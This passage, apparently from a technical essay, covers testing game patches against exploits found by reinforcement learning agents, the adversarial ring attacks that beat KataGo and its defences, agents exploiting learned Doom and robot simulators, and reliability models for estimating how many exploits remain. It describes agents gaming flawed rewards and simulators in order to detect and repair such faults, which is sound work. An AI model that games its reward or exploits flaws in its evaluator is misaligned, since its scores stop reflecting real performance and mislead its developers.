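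0.2 × 0.031 / (0.2 × 0.031 + 0.8) = 0.8%.

This seems reassuring, but a failed fix can also make the exploit harder to find. If it lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.1, five clean runs happen 59% of the time, and the chance that the fix has failed is

0.2 × 0.59 / (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8) = 13%.

The penalties in hide-and-seek had this kind of effect. New runs should therefore last longer than the original search, and developers should assume a lower *p* than they measured before the patch.

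### When another exploit pays better

The calculation fails completely if a more rewarding exploit attracts every run. For example, the yard might also have a gap in the fence. Before the patch, either launching a parcel or carrying it through the gap earns about 100 points a round, and half of the agents learn each trick. After a poor fix, launching still works, but it takes longer and earns only 90 points.

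Now every agent may learn to use the gap. The probability that a run ends with a launch is close to zero, and

(1 − 0)ⁿ = 1

however many runs the developers do. They could train 100 agents, never see a launch and conclude that the fix worked. If they later close the gap, agents will start launching parcels again. The developers might then blame the repair to the fence for a fault that had been there all along.

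Something similar could easily happen in a real game, as the two dominant shots in NHL 26 suggest.

One solution is to withhold the reward for known strategies, as Fuchs and colleagues did. The developers could stop rewarding parcels that go through the gap, or close the gap temporarily. They could also directly reward behaviour that resembles the exploit, such as getting a parcel more than a metre into the air without lifting it. Then it wouldn't matter that launching earns less reward than other ways of delivering parcels.

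The load-testing experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives some idea of how much a direct reward can help agents find bugs. In a simple game about balancing a pole on a cart, they marked two places as simulated performance bugs. Agents trained only to play well reached at least one in a median of 706 out of 1,000 rounds, while agents that also earned 50 points for each bug they found did so in 984. Both places were easy to reach, so the gain could be quite different for a difficult exploit. Developers also have to know what to reward, which limits this method to exploits they have already seen and fairly close variants.

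### Testing what the patch changed

A fix can stop the exploit and still damage the game. With the solver settings used earlier (a fraction of 0.2 and sixty steps a second), the separation speed in metres per second is 12 times the overlap in metres. A cap of 3 metres per second therefore changes nothing until objects overlap by more than 25 centimetres. Ordinary play may never produce an overlap that deep, so a general test could pass without triggering the cap. Deeper overlaps now take longer to resolve, which could conceivably give the robot time to force a parcel through a thin wall.

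*Regression testing of massively multiplayer online role-playing games* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a reinforcement learning agent to explore several versions of a game and look for differences in behaviour, which may be regressions. This is the method by Ma and others mentioned earlier in connection with game testing. The researchers call their preliminary results on commercial games promising.

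Comparing the two builds is a good way to look for side effects, but it can't show that an exploit is gone. If the robot can launch a parcel from a tall crate in both builds, the comparison shows no difference. Intended changes also show up as differences, so someone has to decide which differences are faults.

Another approach is to aim the agent at particular functions in the code. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, trains an agent on recordings of human testers. The agent receives the name of a target function and the call stack, which lists the functions the game is currently running, and tries to choose actions that make the game run the target.

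The researchers tried it on Crafter, a survival game, and on a simpler robot game built with the Godot engine. The table compares their best agent with and without the call stack:

| Measure | Without call stack | With call stack |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached, Crafter | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| Target reached, Godot game | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Functions covered, Crafter | 93.0% | 96.9% |
| Functions covered, Godot game | 72.0% | 79.5% |

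With two other learning methods, the call stack raised the success rate by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points. These gains are useful, but the success rate measures how often the agent runs a function, not how often it finds a fault there, and a function can work correctly a thousand times and still fail on one unusual input.

The method also has a weakness in testing fixes for physics exploits. Adaikkappan and colleagues removed functions that run at every step from the list of targets, because an agent reaches them whatever it does. A contact solver normally runs at every step, so it would be removed too. The developers could put the code for capped collisions in its own function, but the agent learns only from recordings, so testers would probably have to trigger that function themselves first. Collecting the call stack slowed these two small games by less than 5 to 8%, though the researchers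 expect the slowdown to be a problem in larger ones.

Game updates also change art files, as well as code. *Three Sources of Game Software*, a page from the regression-testing project *GameRTS*, gives data on three commercial games. In one of them, developers saved 9,939 changes involving art files in a single month, compared with 2,678 involving code. Replacing a crate's model may also change its collision shape, and a test aimed only at changed functions could miss this. The *GameRTS* paper says that ordinary regression testing doesn't suit games well, because updates are frequent and tests take a long time.

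### Checking legitimate play

The developers should also confirm that the robot can still do its job. They can have people play the patched build and run scripts for ordinary tasks, such as stacking crates and carrying parcels to the depot. They can also test an old policy that delivered parcels without using exploits, but a lower score may only mean that it hasn't adapted to the new physics. They should retrain the policy and compare several runs before concluding that the patch has made the job harder. Passing these tests shows only that the tested activities still work.

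A regression found at this stage needs another fix, which can cause another regression. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues study such sequences in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. These regressions also increase the number of exploits left in an engine, which matters when estimating that number.

Once a fix has passed, the saved recording and the script of variations should become permanent tests for every later build, because later changes can undo the fix. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, in 2013, but a change in 2016 brought it back, and Stone lists it among the flaws that attackers were using in 2022. One game developer surveyed by Truelove and colleagues described a more ordinary case, in which a careless colleague removes a fix while merging code.

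## Repairing opponents and simulators that are themselves trained

When the faulty part of a game is a neural network, developers have no line of code to correct, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusted together. Nobody knows which numbers to change to remove one mistake without affecting anything else. The usual fix is to train the network further on situations in which it fails. Developers can't tell what the fix covers by reading the new numbers, so they have to check by attacking the network again.

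The network may be an opponent with weak spots like those of the NHL 26 goalkeeper, or a simulator that has learned to predict what happens next in a game.

### Beating KataGo

The best-documented repairs of a trained opponent are those made to KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It also searches ahead before each move, and its strength depends partly on how many positions, called visits, it examines. With 64 visits per move, it already plays better than any human.

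Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query the network for its move in any position but couldn't see its internal values. Training the first attack took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points.

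The researchers fixed this exploit with ordinary code, adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. The researchers then searched again and found a different exploit, the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

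The cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attack took 2,223 GPU days, about 109 times as many as the first attack, though the comparison is a little unfair because the second attacker also learned to beat KataGo with search. The attack worked just as well with the passing rule switched off, so the rule hadn't created the weakness.

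Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They make only legal moves, so the flaw is in KataGo, and changing the rules of Go would be an odd response. A studio that sold a game with such an opponent would still have a problem, because its customers could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

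### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this defence and two others. New attacks beat all three:

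| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a tiny group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
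| Different type of network | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

More search helps the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, the 65% in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits.

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo's developer added gift positions and new ring positions to the training data in February 2024. The May network was trained on them, but a further ring attack still beat it.

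For the second defence, the researchers deliberately ran the patch-and-rediscover cycle nine times. Each time, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The repairs lasted in that each defender could beat all the earlier attackers if it had at least 16 visits. But the ninth attacker still won, using about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the defender.

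The attackers did rather badly in rounds five, six and eight, but the ninth attacker could also beat the defenders from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A team that stopped after any of those three rounds might have concluded that the defence had worked.

The separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing, but its win rate at 4,096 visits levelled off at 4%. Testing the final defender only with this attacker, and only at high search, would have made it look nearly safe.

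The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches and so might misread a ring that stretches across the whole board. The researchers trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans but still lost to a ring attack. The researchers now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter a ring.

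Rings of stones in Go can differ in size, position, surrounding stones and the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human, but a network trained on some rings doesn't reliably handle the others. Even ten yes-or-no features would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of ring, and an attacker needs just one that the defender gets wrong. A corrected formula in a physics engine applies to every collision that uses it, but further training on examples seems to carry over much less widely, at least in Go.

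### Attempts since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games starting from 24 recorded openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat this network 23.9% of the time and a purely convolutional network 70.4% of the time. The mixed network reads rings better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it. KataGo's retrained networks had done even better against the original attacker and still lost to new attackers.

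KataGo itself switched to transformer networks for its training games in August 2026, mainly because they are stronger and more efficient. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. Their official ratings don't show how they would fare, because the ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, which are not especially likely to try a ring.

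In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more varied attacks that take less computing to find, so that a defender can train on many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible method, MADRID, which collects varied situations that a trained player handles badly, without training an attacker. A defender could train on those situations, but whether that would stop a new ring attack is an open question.

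### Cheating in a learned version of Doom

A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a network that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and the agent's action. Training in one can be faster or safer than training in the original environment. But an agent trained this way can exploit the simulator's mistakes, which are faults that the real game doesn't have.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a simulator of a scenario in the shooting game Doom, where monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Finally, they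 used an evolutionary search to train a small controller entirely inside this simulator.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. Nothing like this works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the predicting network's internal state, which is a little like letting a player read the game's memory.

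Their remedy was randomness. Sticky actions in an Atari game interfere with the agent's controls, but here the researchers made the world itself less predictable. The model gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called temperature determines how often it picks an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in Doom |
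|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in Doom, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model had stopped firing, so any behaviour would have scored well there, without a clever trick.

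A temperature of 1.15 worked best, but scores varied widely from round to round, with a standard deviation of 556. At 1.30 the simulated world was so erratic that the agent learned less. The researchers could identify the best setting only by testing in Doom. Even at that setting, the model still wrongly predicted that certain movements put out fireballs, though the agent found this error harder to rely on.

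The model at 1.15 was also inaccurate, underestimating the agent's score by 174 steps, but that may not matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts a model as safe if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, even if its errors are large. The paper also proves that any case of exploiting a model can be converted into a case of exploiting a badly chosen reward, but not the other way round.

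### Refitting the model

A more direct repair is to show the model what really happens when the agent tries its trick. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this old engineering habit into a procedure known as data aggregation:

1. Fit a model to some data from the real system.
2. Train a policy in the model.
3. Run the policy in the real system and record what happens.
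4. Add the recording to all the earlier data, along with an equal amount of exploration data, such as recordings of an expert.
5. Fit the model again and return to step 2.

In the real Doom game, the agent would repeat the movements that stopped fireballs in the model and get hit. The next model would train on recordings of those hits, so the trick should stop working. Nobody has to search for the model's mistakes separately, because running a policy that exploits them in the real game will record what actually happens in those situations.

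Without the exploration data, recordings of the agent's own play gradually outnumber all the other data, and the model can become poor at predicting better ways to play. In tests on a simulated helicopter, an older method that used expert flights only in the first round improved for a while and then stopped. Data aggregation kept improving and, in the hovering task, eventually outperformed the expert.

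*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the Doom work, also says that harder tasks would require repeatedly collecting data and refitting the world model. Random play was enough for Doom, but it would never reach most of a large game.

### What the guarantee says

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how badly this procedure can do. Let *J* be a policy's expected total cost in the real system, so that lower is better, with later costs counting for less. Then for any comparison policy *π′*,

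*J*(best) ≤ *J*(mixture) ≤ *J*(*π′*) + *e*₁ + *c* × *H* × (*e*₂ + *e*₃).

"Best" is the best policy from any round, and "mixture" means picking one of the rounds' policies at random for each attempt. The other symbols are:

- *e*₁: how far the trained policies fall short of *π′* inside the learned models, on average.
- *c*: how poorly the exploration data covers *π′*. If *π′* meets some situation five times as often as the data does, *c* is at least 5.
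- *e*₂: the average prediction error of the best single model of the chosen type, on data from all the rounds.
- *e*₃: the extra error from having to choose each model before seeing the later data. With a suitable fitting method, it shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.
- *H*: a factor that converts prediction errors into costs, equal to *γR*/(1 − *γ*)², where *R* is the range of possible costs per step and *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

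If costs run from 0 to 1 and *γ* is 0.99, the total cost can't exceed 100, but *H* is 9,900. Even with perfect coverage (*c* = 1), an error *e*₂ of 0.01 allows a loss of 99, so the guarantee is almost worthless. An error of 0.001 allows a loss of 9.9. The result is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting a score.

This limit is useful mainly because refitting removes its dependence on how well the original data covers the new policy. If developers fit the model once and never refit it, that coverage can be arbitrarily bad, because training pushes the policy towards places where the model is too optimistic, and these are often places with little data.

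### Which conditions a studio can meet

Suppose a studio trains agents in a learned copy of its own finished game:

| Condition | Does the studio meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can run each new policy in the real system | Yes, by running the original game |
| The real system stays the same | Only in a frozen build |
| It knows the cost or reward | Usually, since the game calculates the score |
| Exploration data covers good play | Partly, through recordings of skilled players |
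| Some model of the chosen type predicts all the data well | Unknown until it tries |
| Training finds a nearly optimal policy in each model | Not guaranteed with reinforcement learning |
| The fitting method makes *e*₃ vanish | Not proven in general for large neural networks |

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) extends the method to learned rewards. It also builds on a version that trains the model on its own earlier predictions, which matters because small errors can accumulate over many simulated steps.

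If the procedure fails despite good training and coverage, the guarantee implies that no model of the chosen type fits the combined data, so the studio needs a better type. The studio should also keep the policies from every round, because the guarantee doesn't cover the last policy unless the policies' behaviour stabilises.

Even if a studio met every condition, it would know only that its agent plays well in the real game. The model could still be badly wrong in places that none of the trained policies visited. That doesn't matter if the studio discards the model after training. But if it sells the generated world as the game, players will be exploring the model itself, and the guarantee doesn't limit the errors they can find there.

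### Recent work on generated worlds

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes attempts to rebuild a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The rebuilt simulators predicted unseen recordings accurately, and the policies trained in them fell in at most one of 512 episodes inside those simulators. In a physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes.

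None of the 10,000 rows of training data contained a fall, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the robot's true movements up to that point, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the original developers' policy.

A different design trained on the same recordings didn't solve the problem. One of its policies fell in every episode, and another avoided falling by standing still. Refitting on the failed runs seems the obvious next step, because it would add the falls missing from the recordings.

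*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) combines fitting the simulator with searching for exploits. One part of the method adjusts the simulator while another looks for the policy whose simulated score differs most from its real score. Data aggregation tests whichever policy scores best in the simulator, so it can miss a fault while a more rewarding exploit exists. Searching for the largest difference should find such faults sooner, but it still requires a way to estimate real scores.

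Learned simulators now also imitate computers. In the systems that *False Prophets* (2026) examines, an agent issues a command and a model predicts what the terminal would print, so no program has to run. An agent trained this way could learn commands that succeed only in the prediction. Developers can check for these fairly easily by running a sample of commands on a real machine and adding the results to the training data. An invented game world has no original to check against, so a person would have to decide what should have happened each time.

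## Estimating how many exploits remain

Developers who have searched and patched several times have a record of what each search found. If new exploits are turning up more slowly, the developers may want to estimate how many are left to help them decide whether to keep searching. Software engineers have worked on the same problem for ordinary bugs since the early 1970s, usually by fitting a curve to the number found so far and extending it.

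The record should measure the search in computing time or training runs, because calendar dates can mislead. If a team halves the number of computers it uses, it will probably find fewer exploits per week even though the engine hasn't changed. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, reports that early researchers used calendar time until 1975, when Musa proposed counting the time a program spends running, which simplified the models and improved their predictions.

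### Curves that level off and curves that don't

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972. Suppose an engine contains *N* exploits and the search finds each of them at the same average rate *r*. Then

finds per hour = *r* × exploits left.

With 20 exploits and a rate of 0.01 per hour for each, the first find takes 5 hours on average and the first ten take about 67 hours. The last one alone takes 100 hours. Goel and Okumoto's model is a smooth version of the same idea, in which the expected number of finds after *T* hours is

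*N* × (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ).

This curve levels off at *N*. Musa and Okumoto proposed a logarithmic curve instead:

*k* × ln(1 + *cT*),

where *k* and *c* come from fitting the data. Finds slow down but never stop. Under Jelinski and Moranda's model each fix lowers the rate of finds by the same amount, whereas here each find lowers it by roughly the same percentage. The table compares the two curves when both start at 0.2 finds per hour, with *k* = 10 and *c* = 0.02:

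| Hours of searching | Finds, Goel–Okumoto | Finds, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| 300 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 53.0 |

A team that had found 19 exploits after 300 hours couldn't tell which model's curve its results were following. Under one model, only one exploit remains, and under the other, the team has found about a third of the exploits it would find in 10,000 hours.

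The models also rest on different assumptions about repair. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that developers fix each fault immediately without adding new ones, and Goel and Okumoto's version keeps this assumption. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) links models without an upper limit to the view that fault-free software is impossible because repairs add new faults. But the logarithmic curve would also fit a program with perfect repairs and an endless supply of ever rarer faults, so a good fit doesn't show that repairs are adding faults.

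Estimates of *N* from the Jelinski–Moranda model have a poor record. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, explain that the usual fitting method gives an infinite *N* whenever the gaps between finds do not tend to lengthen. Lyu's article includes a typical series of 24 failures over about 71 hours. After the first 15, the gaps were not yet lengthening, so a team that fitted the model then would have got an infinite estimate. The series has only nine more failures, the last after a gap of 10.7 hours.

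The opposite error, underestimating how many faults remain, is more dangerous. In one set of real failure data, the fitted model implied after the 25th failure that no faults remained. The program failed again, and the new estimate still implied that none remained. Littlewood and Sofer found the model too optimistic on almost every data set they tried. They point out that the data come from the early part of the decline, while *N* depends on where the line reaches zero. A small error in the slope can move that point a long way.

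### When some exploits are harder to find

Real exploits differ in how easily a search finds them. Suppose an engine has 5 easy exploits, each found at an average rate of once per day, and 15 hard ones, each found at a rate of 0.01 per day. In the first five days, the search would find 5.7 exploits on average, about 5 of them easy. In the next five days, it would find only 0.73 new ones on average.

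Between 13 and 14 of the 20 exploits would remain, but fitting the equal-rate curve to these two numbers would give an estimated total of 6.5, which implies that almost none are left. The estimate is too low because the early finds show how quickly the easy exploits are running out but give little information about the hard ones.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, avoided having to know the mixture by working out the worst one. They later set out the argument again in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). It has four steps:

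1. An exploit with rate *r* survives a search of length *T* with probability e⁻ʳᵀ.
2. Its expected contribution to the rate of finds after that is therefore *r* × e⁻ʳᵀ.
3. This is small for an easy exploit, which is probably gone, and for a hard one, which seldom turns up. It is largest when *r* = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*).
4. Together, *N* exploits can contribute at most *N*/(e*T*).

In the example with 20 exploits, the limit after 100 days is 20/(2.718 × 100), or 0.074 finds per day. The expected rate is 0.055, fairly close to the limit, because the hard exploits happen to have the worst possible discovery rate for a 100-day search.

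The bound also gives a rough estimate of how long developers must search before they have a 90% chance of going a week without finding an exploit. They may need up to 3.7 weeks for each exploit present at the start, or about 74 weeks for 20 exploits. They may need much less time if the exploits differ widely in how hard they are to find.

But developers have to estimate *N*, the original number of exploits, themselves, because the calculation ignores what the search has found. The bound then limits how often the remaining exploits should turn up, but it doesn't show how many there are. It also applies only to the average rate, so the actual rate can be higher. A single exploit with the worst possible rate has a 37% chance of surviving the search, and if it does, its rate is 1/*T*, almost three times the bound. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability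 Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested for software faults.

### Why finds may fall only as 1/*T*

Large programs can stay close to this worst case for a long time. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, cite Adams's measurements of IBM mainframe operating systems. After *T* tests, the chance that the next one would fail was about *k*/*T*, for some constant *k*. Brady, Anderson and Ball had worked out an explanation in 1995 and 1996, around when Bishop and Bloomfield published their bound.

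This happens because such programs have faults at every level of difficulty. If the number of faults with a rate near *r* is proportional to 1/*r*, with constant *k*, each tenfold range of rates contains about 2.3*k* faults. By the time a search has found most of the faults in one range, it has started finding those in the next. The total found then grows with the logarithm of *T*, as it does on Musa and Okumoto's curve. With *k* = 10, a search finds about 23 exploits between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000, and needs another 90,000 hours to find the next 23.

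The two results are consistent. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound applies to any mixture of a known number of faults, and the *k*/*T* law describes a mixture that follows the bound's 1/*T* decline, with *k* no larger than *N*/e. A program with finitely many faults can't follow the law forever. Brady and colleagues derive it for cases where the number of tests is much larger than the initial number of faults but much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

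Both results also require the search to keep exploring the game in the same way. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, describes a small program that runs a common section of code and then one of two equally long branches. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users later divide their runs evenly, the upper limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. A patched level could have the same problem if agents spent nearly all their training in one half of it. Brady and colleagues also observe that when a team has reached diminishing returns, a new tester often finds important bugs quite quickly.

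### Fixes that create new exploits

So far, every fix has removed one exploit and added none. Suppose instead that each fix creates *q* new exploits on average. If the engine starts with 20 exploits and *q* is 0.2, fixing them creates 4 more, fixing those creates 0.8, and so on:

20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25.

For any *q* below 1, the expected total is *N*/(1 − *q*), which rises steeply as *q* approaches 1. With *N* = 20, the expected total is 40 exploits at *q* = 0.5 and 200 at *q* = 0.9.

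A fix that fails completely can count as creating one exploit, because developers have to find and fix the old one again. Yin and colleagues measured failure rates of 15 to 24% for fixes in operating systems. If game engines are similar and each bad fix leaves one exploit behind, *q* would be around 0.2.

If *q* is exactly 1, the average number of exploits left stays at 20 however many the developers fix. They can still finish through a run of fixes that create no new exploits, but the expected number of fixes is infinite. If *q* is above 1, the number left tends to grow. Suppose each fix creates 1.2 new exploits on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, the standard one for random counts. The developers then have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of ever getting from 20 exploits to none.

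Exploits created by patches also complicate the bound *N*/(e*T*). Replacing *N* with 25 isn't safe, because an exploit created by yesterday's patch has survived only one day of searching. Bishop writes that faulty corrections can produce a saw-tooth pattern of failure rates, although the bound should still hold over long enough periods. A jump in discoveries after a patch is therefore worth investigating.

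Developers can estimate *q* by trying each new exploit on older builds. If the exploit works there, the latest patch didn't create it. They need to reproduce the exploit by hand or retrain the agent, as they do when they test a fix.

### Fitting the NHL 26 series

The longer search in EA's hockey study, with 10, 6 and 3 finds in successive blocks of ten runs, gives a short series to try this on. At equal intervals, the Goel–Okumoto curve falls by a constant ratio. The best-fitting ratio here is 0.56, so each block should yield a little over half as many finds as the one before. The table also shows the best-fitting logarithmic curve:

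| Runs | Actual finds | Constant ratio | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 31–60 | None made | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| All runs after 30 | None made | 4.0 | No limit |

If the ratio is constant, about 4 of an estimated 23 strategies remain to be found. Both curves fit well, but the logarithmic curve predicts twice as many new strategies in the next 30 runs and has no upper limit.

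The estimate of 4 is also sensitive to luck. If the last block had produced 5 finds, the same method would have given an estimate of 10 or 11 remaining strategies, and with only 1 find, about 1. The first block couldn't have produced more than 10 finds, because each run adds at most one strategy, so the series can't show whether strategies were plentiful at the start or extremely plentiful.

Fuchs and colleagues excluded each find instead of patching it, so the series contains no information about *q*. Real patches might have slowed the decline or removed several strategies at once.

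The total also depends on the 2-metre rule for telling strategies apart. Halving that distance would let up to four times as many spots fit into the same area of ice. Fuchs and colleagues mention that a tester could choose 4 metres instead, and they expect fewer strategies if the rule ignores the type of shot. The estimate can therefore change even when the goalkeeper stays the same. Some of the strategies may also be legitimate ways to score, so the number of remaining exploits could be well below 4 even if the fit is right.

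Of the last 20 runs, 11 found no new exploits, but some of those agents may just have got stuck. If half of them would have found one with longer training, much of the decline came from a weak search. Fuchs and colleagues had a practical reason to stop at 30 runs, since each new exploit was taking more runs to find, but the results don't support a firm estimate of how many exploits remained.

### Why agents don't fit the models

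Jelinski and Moranda's model assumes that exploits are found at random, with every remaining exploit equally likely to be next. Models that give exploits different discovery rates still keep each rate fixed. A learning agent instead moves towards the most rewarding exploit it can reach.

Imagine an engine with 20 exploits worth 100 points, 99 points and so on down to 81, and an agent that always finds the best one available. If developers patch each exploit after the agent finds it, the agent will find one per run for 20 runs and then none. After 19 runs, the gaps between finds haven't lengthened, so the usual method gives an infinite estimate of the number of exploits remaining, even though only one is left.

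Without patches, the same agent finds the 100-point exploit every time, so the series of new exploits seems to end after one run. The 20 ordinary NHL runs were nearly as misleading because they kept ending in the same two shots.

Rates can also change during training. For example, box surfing became much more likely once the hiders had locked the ramps, which a curve fitted to the earlier rounds could not have predicted.

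The models are better suited to searchers whose attempts are closer to random, such as a fuzzer that ignores its own results or a crowd of players with many different aims. With reward-seeking agents, developers can at least withhold the reward for known exploits, use several seeds and keep the amount of training fixed. This makes the series easier to compare from one build to the next, even if the estimate of *N* remains poor.

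### The chance that the next find is new

Developers can sometimes estimate whether another run is worthwhile without estimating how many exploits are left. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies a method that ecologists use when they trap insects in a rainforest. The species they have caught only once give an idea of how many insects belong to species they haven't caught yet. The Good–Turing estimate is

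chance that the next find is new = kinds seen exactly once / total finds.

Suppose 40 separate training runs on the same build each end in an exploit. One exploit appears 20 times, another 12 times, a third 5 times, and three others once each. Dividing the three exploits seen only once by the 40 runs gives an estimated 7.5% chance that another run will end in a new exploit. That chance could come from one undiscovered exploit or from a hundred very rare ones, so the estimate helps in deciding whether to do another run but doesn't show how many exploits remain.

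In the 20 ordinary NHL runs, neither shot appeared only once, so the estimate is 0/20, or zero. Twenty runs are too few to establish that the chance is really zero. If each run had a 14% chance of producing something else, all 20 would still miss it about 5% of the time. The estimate also applies only to further runs with the same reward. When Fuchs and colleagues changed the reward, new strategies appeared immediately.

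The method doesn't work on the later search, because each run avoided the strategies already on the list, which meant every strategy appeared only once. Dividing the 19 strategies by the 30 runs would give a 63% chance that the next run finds a new one, but only 3 of the last 10 runs did.

A team that has found no exploits can apply the method to map locations or code branches instead. If the software can detect an exploit, a first exploit would count as something new, so the chance of reaching anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding an exploit.

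This limit can be very loose. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the 100th test is the first to enter a rarely used part of the code, where it runs about 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, far above the maximum of 1. The paper instead counts the tests that contain something seen only once, which are 3 of the 100 in this example. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. An agent that slips through a wall might similarly visit hundreds of new places in one attempt, and those should count as a single discovery.

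Searches that learn from their results cause a more serious error. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for a fuzzer that builds on its successful inputs, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search goes on. An engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Böhme's early tests on six programs had suggested that the estimates hold up reasonably well for such fuzzers.

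Researchers have since suggested waiting until the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice, by which point the fuzzer's results may provide little new information to guide it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out experiments to check this, partly on artificial programs where they know how much code a test can reach. They describe estimating the maximum reachable code in real programs as an open problem.

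A reinforcement learning agent also learns from its results, so the samples should again be separate training runs. A training run takes much more compute than a fuzzer input, so a team may have 20 samples where a fuzzer has billions.

### What a proof could guarantee

More searching can lower these estimates, but it can't show that an exploit is impossible. A formal proof can show this for a stated property. Böhme explains that if a verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, the property is guaranteed to hold for every input.

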